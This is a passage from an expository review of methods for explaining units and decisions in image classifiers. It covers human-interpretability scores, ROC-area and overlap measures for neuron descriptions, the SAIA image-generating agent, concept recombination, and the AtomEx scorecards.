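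They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The average score for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Borowski and colleagues therefore measured their 92% accuracy on an unusually favourable network.

More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. A similar pattern appeared within a single network, where differences in design could not be the cause. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Scores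 were also higher in wider layers and in later layers, apart from dips near the beginning and end of the networks.

A high score doesn't mean that a unit helps the network classify images. The ResNet-50 already scored above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Someone could predict that a blue photograph would give such a unit a high value, even though the network could not yet tell a dog from a car. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that if developers optimise networks for the score, the networks could score well but remain hard for people to understand.

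### Ranking photographs against a written description

People who look at a unit's top photographs still have to work out what they have in common. A written description such as "dog faces" names the shared feature. To test a description, researchers label every photograph in a collection by whether it fits, then compare the labels with the unit's values.

A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which Neuhaus and colleagues used to compare photographs of hummingbirds with photographs of feeders. To draw the curve, we go down the unit's ranking from the top, taking a step up for every photograph that fits the description and a step to the right for every photograph that does not. For example, a ranking of six photographs might be:

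fits, fits, does not fit, fits, does not fit, does not fit

The curve crosses a three-by-three grid. Each square represents a pair of one fitting and one non-fitting photograph, and the square lies under the curve if the fitting photograph ranks higher. Eight of the nine squares lie under the curve, so the area under it is 8/9, or about 0.89. The area is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen fitting photograph outranks a randomly chosen non-fitting one.

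### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 ways of scoring a description. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary unit that is active for pets and inactive for everything else. The collection contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Share of active photographs that fit | Share of fitting photographs that are active | Overlap |
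|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of photographs that both fit the description and are active, divided by the number that fit, are active, or both. Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the single best description. "Animal" ties with "pet" on the share of active photographs that fit, and "dog" and "cat" tie with "pet" on the share of fitting photographs that are active.

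Researchers often show people only the photographs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. This measures the share of those photographs that fit, so it cannot reveal that a description is too broad. For example, if a unit responds only to dogs, people will agree that "animals" describes its top photographs, even though the unit does not respond to other animals.

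To test the measures on real units, Oikarinen and colleagues started with the correct labels for each unit and damaged them in two ways. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they removed half of the labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they added random wrong labels until there were twice as many. A reliable measure should give a lower value in both cases. The table shows how often the value fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language models:

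| Measure | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active items that fit | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of fitting items that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| ROC area, items ranked by the unit | 52.8% | 100% |
| ROC area, items ranked by the description | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

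The ROC area appears twice because we can calculate it in two directions. The first measures how often the unit gives a higher value to a photograph that fits the description than to one that doesn't, as in the example with six photographs. The second measures how often the description fits a photograph that activates the unit better than one that doesn't, counting ties as half.

Most of the failures happen because the feature is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show dog faces, and a unit ranks these 20 at the top. The description "spaniel faces" fits 10 of them. Each spaniel outranks all 980 photographs without dog faces and, on average, half of the 10 other dogs. The area under the ROC curve is (980 + 5)/990, or 0.995, although the description misses half of what the unit responds to. If 500 of the photographs showed dog faces, including 250 spaniels, the area would be only 0.83.

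Calculating the area in the other direction hides descriptions that are too broad. Suppose the description "animal faces" fits the 20 dogs and 20 other animals. Each dog then ranks above the 960 photographs without animal faces and ties with the 20 other animals. Counting each tie as half, the area is (960 + 10)/980, or 0.99. In both directions, the comparisons with hundreds of irrelevant photographs far outnumber the few that would reveal the mistake.

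Rank correlation does badly in both tests because it gives as much weight to the order of the irrelevant photographs as to the order of the top-ranked ones. It is better suited to a set like the 16 bananas that Lake and colleagues used, where every photograph belongs to the class. Ordinary correlation uses values instead of ranks, so a few photographs that produce very high activations can have a large effect.

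The choice of photographs also matters. With a sample drawn half from the top of the unit's ranking and half at random, ordinary correlation failed because it dropped for only 60.3% of units when the description was too broad.

Real mistakes in descriptions are not random. A unit for dog faces probably responds more strongly to wolves than to flamingos, so a description that wrongly includes wolves should be harder to catch. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test for broad descriptions using real, more general categories and report essentially identical results. They regard passing these tests as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a measure is reliable.

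### Output units as a check

Nobody knows the correct description for most units inside a network. Output units are an exception because training assigns each one a class. The output unit for "beagle" should respond to beagles, so researchers can check whether a measure scores that description higher than "school bus" or "teapot".

Oikarinen and colleagues scored every combination of a unit and a description, ranked the combinations, and summarised the ranking with a measure much like the average precision used for the horse classifiers. Ordinary correlation reached 0.88, overlap 0.81, ROC area 0.77 or 0.76 depending on the direction, and rank correlation only 0.09. These results agree well with those from the tests on damaged labels, although the method is quite different.

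An output unit may not have learned exactly what its class name describes. The Fisher vector classifier's horse score also responded to a source tag, but "horse" would still have been a better description of it than any other class name. Output units are therefore useful for comparing measures, but a high value for the class name does not rule out a spurious feature. Testing for such a feature requires photographs in which it and the object appear separately.

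### An agent that makes its own test images

A program can generate such photographs when a collection lacks them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that does this. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model that can also interpret images. The agent takes an image classifier and a class, and looks for other attributes that raise the class score. It can look up the highest-scoring photographs in a collection, generate or edit images, and have the classifier score them.

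When the agent has settled on a description, it tests the description on new images:

1. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for images that should score high and images that should score low. All of them contain the object, but only the first group has the suspected attribute.
2. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are too similar, the agent looks for the reason and begins another round of experiments. It stops after ten rounds at most, but usually needs only two to four.

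In one case, the agent concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. Among the new images, those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, whether or not the setting was educational, so the agent revised its description.

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known faults. Each combines an object detector with a second program that lowers the score if a chosen attribute is missing, for example if a bird is not on a beach. They judged each description by the share of 20 generated images for which it correctly predicted a high or low score. This share rose over successive rounds, and the agent did better than three methods that did not revise their conclusions, including one that took the best of ten independent attempts.

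SAIA had a smaller advantage in another comparison, where a language model was given the true fault and chose which of two descriptions came closer to it. For classifiers with strong faults, it chose SAIA's description over another method's in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

The agent also had trouble when either of two attributes was enough for a high score. It identified both attributes for only one of five such classifiers, compared with four of five when a high score required both. Li and colleagues think the agent stops looking once it has found one attribute. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to benches that are wooden or on a beach. The description "wooden benches" is too narrow, but it will predict the scores correctly until the test includes a metal bench on a beach. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests with generated images tend to miss descriptions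 that are too narrow, because we know from the prompts only some of the images that a description fits.

SAIA also found faults in widely used models. CLIP matched photographs to the word "teacher" more strongly when they showed a classroom, and the object detector YOLOv8 gave pedestrians higher scores when they were on a crosswalk. These findings are better supported than a correlation in existing photographs, because the agent chose which images would contain the attribute. But a generated teacher outside a classroom may also wear different clothes or stand in a different pose. Adding a crosswalk to an otherwise unchanged street scene would be a stricter test. Li and colleagues note that the results also depend on the quality of the generated images and on the language model's expectations. The agent did worse on faults that seemed unnatural, such as an apron detector that gave higher scores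 when men wore the apron.

### Putting the explanation back into the network

Researchers can also build a test image from the explanation. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, extracted six features for each ImageNet class from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50. They found the small piece of a photograph that best matched each feature and joined the six pieces into one picture. If the features explain the class, the network should assign the combined picture to that class.

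In the stricter version, the researchers took the pieces only from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", the pieces came from photographs labelled balloon, racket, wooden spoon, rugby ball and, twice, volleyball. The network labelled the combined picture "basketball". This worked for 71% of the 1,000 classes, but for only 30% when they took the features from an earlier layer.

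A success shows that the six pieces are enough to produce the label in this arrangement, but not that the network relies on them in ordinary photographs, which look nothing like a stack of six fragments. In one failure, the pieces for "Alaskan malamute" showed a more generic dog, and the network labeled the combined picture "Eskimo dog".

### Predicting a classifier from a scorecard

An explanation can also provide a rule for predicting the classifier's final decision. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) developed scorecards for a vision transformer. A program divides each photograph into regions that recur across a class, such as the wheels, window rows and yellow panels of a school bus. A region earns a fixed number of points if it covers enough of the photograph, and the photograph passes if its total is high enough. In one example, where passing required 5 points, a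 school bus earned 14 and an ambulance earned 2, for its wheels.

When a program applied the cards, they matched the network's decisions in 98.4% of cases, averaged over 20 random classes with accepted and rejected photographs weighted equally. Like the ROC area, this average can hide poor results on difficult comparisons when most are easy, and most of the rejected photographs were easy because they showed something quite different from the class. Among photographs from the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62% of those that the network rejected, and for beagles just 16%.

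Tredowicz and colleagues then tested whether people could use the cards. Thirty participants studied the cards for three classes, each with six solved examples, but did not learn the class names. For each class, they predicted the network's answers for eight new photographs. They were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 87.5% for applying the cards perfectly.

| Photographs | Network's answer | Correct predictions |
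|---|---|---|
| The target class | Yes | 79.3% |
| Look-alikes that the network accepts | Yes | 63.3% |
| Look-alikes that only the card accepts | No | 30.0% |
| Look-alikes that both reject | No | 53.3% |
| Other objects of the same kind | No | 45.6% |

The participants may have worked out from the solved examples that one class was "beagle" and then answered yes to anything that looked like one. The researchers report no comparison group that saw the examples without the card, so we can't tell how much the card helped. Some evidence suggests that people used the card. They answered yes to 70% of the look-alikes that only the card accepted, compared with 46.7% of those that both the card and the network rejected. But this comparison involves only nine photographs, and those the card accepted may have looked more like the target.

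Tredowicz and colleagues also edited photographs to test whether the explanation still predicted the network's decisions. They had learned the regions by training a simpler model to imitate the network, and had derived the cards from that model. When replacing a region that counted in favour of the class changed the network's decision, it also changed the simpler model's decision in only 2% to 4% of cases. The cards did little better when the researchers removed parts of the photographs. But for beagles and school buses, replacing all the supporting regions changed the network's decision about 70 percentage points more often than replacing an area of the same shape elsewhere. The cards therefore identify regions that the network depends on, but their points and thresholds do not describe how it combines them.
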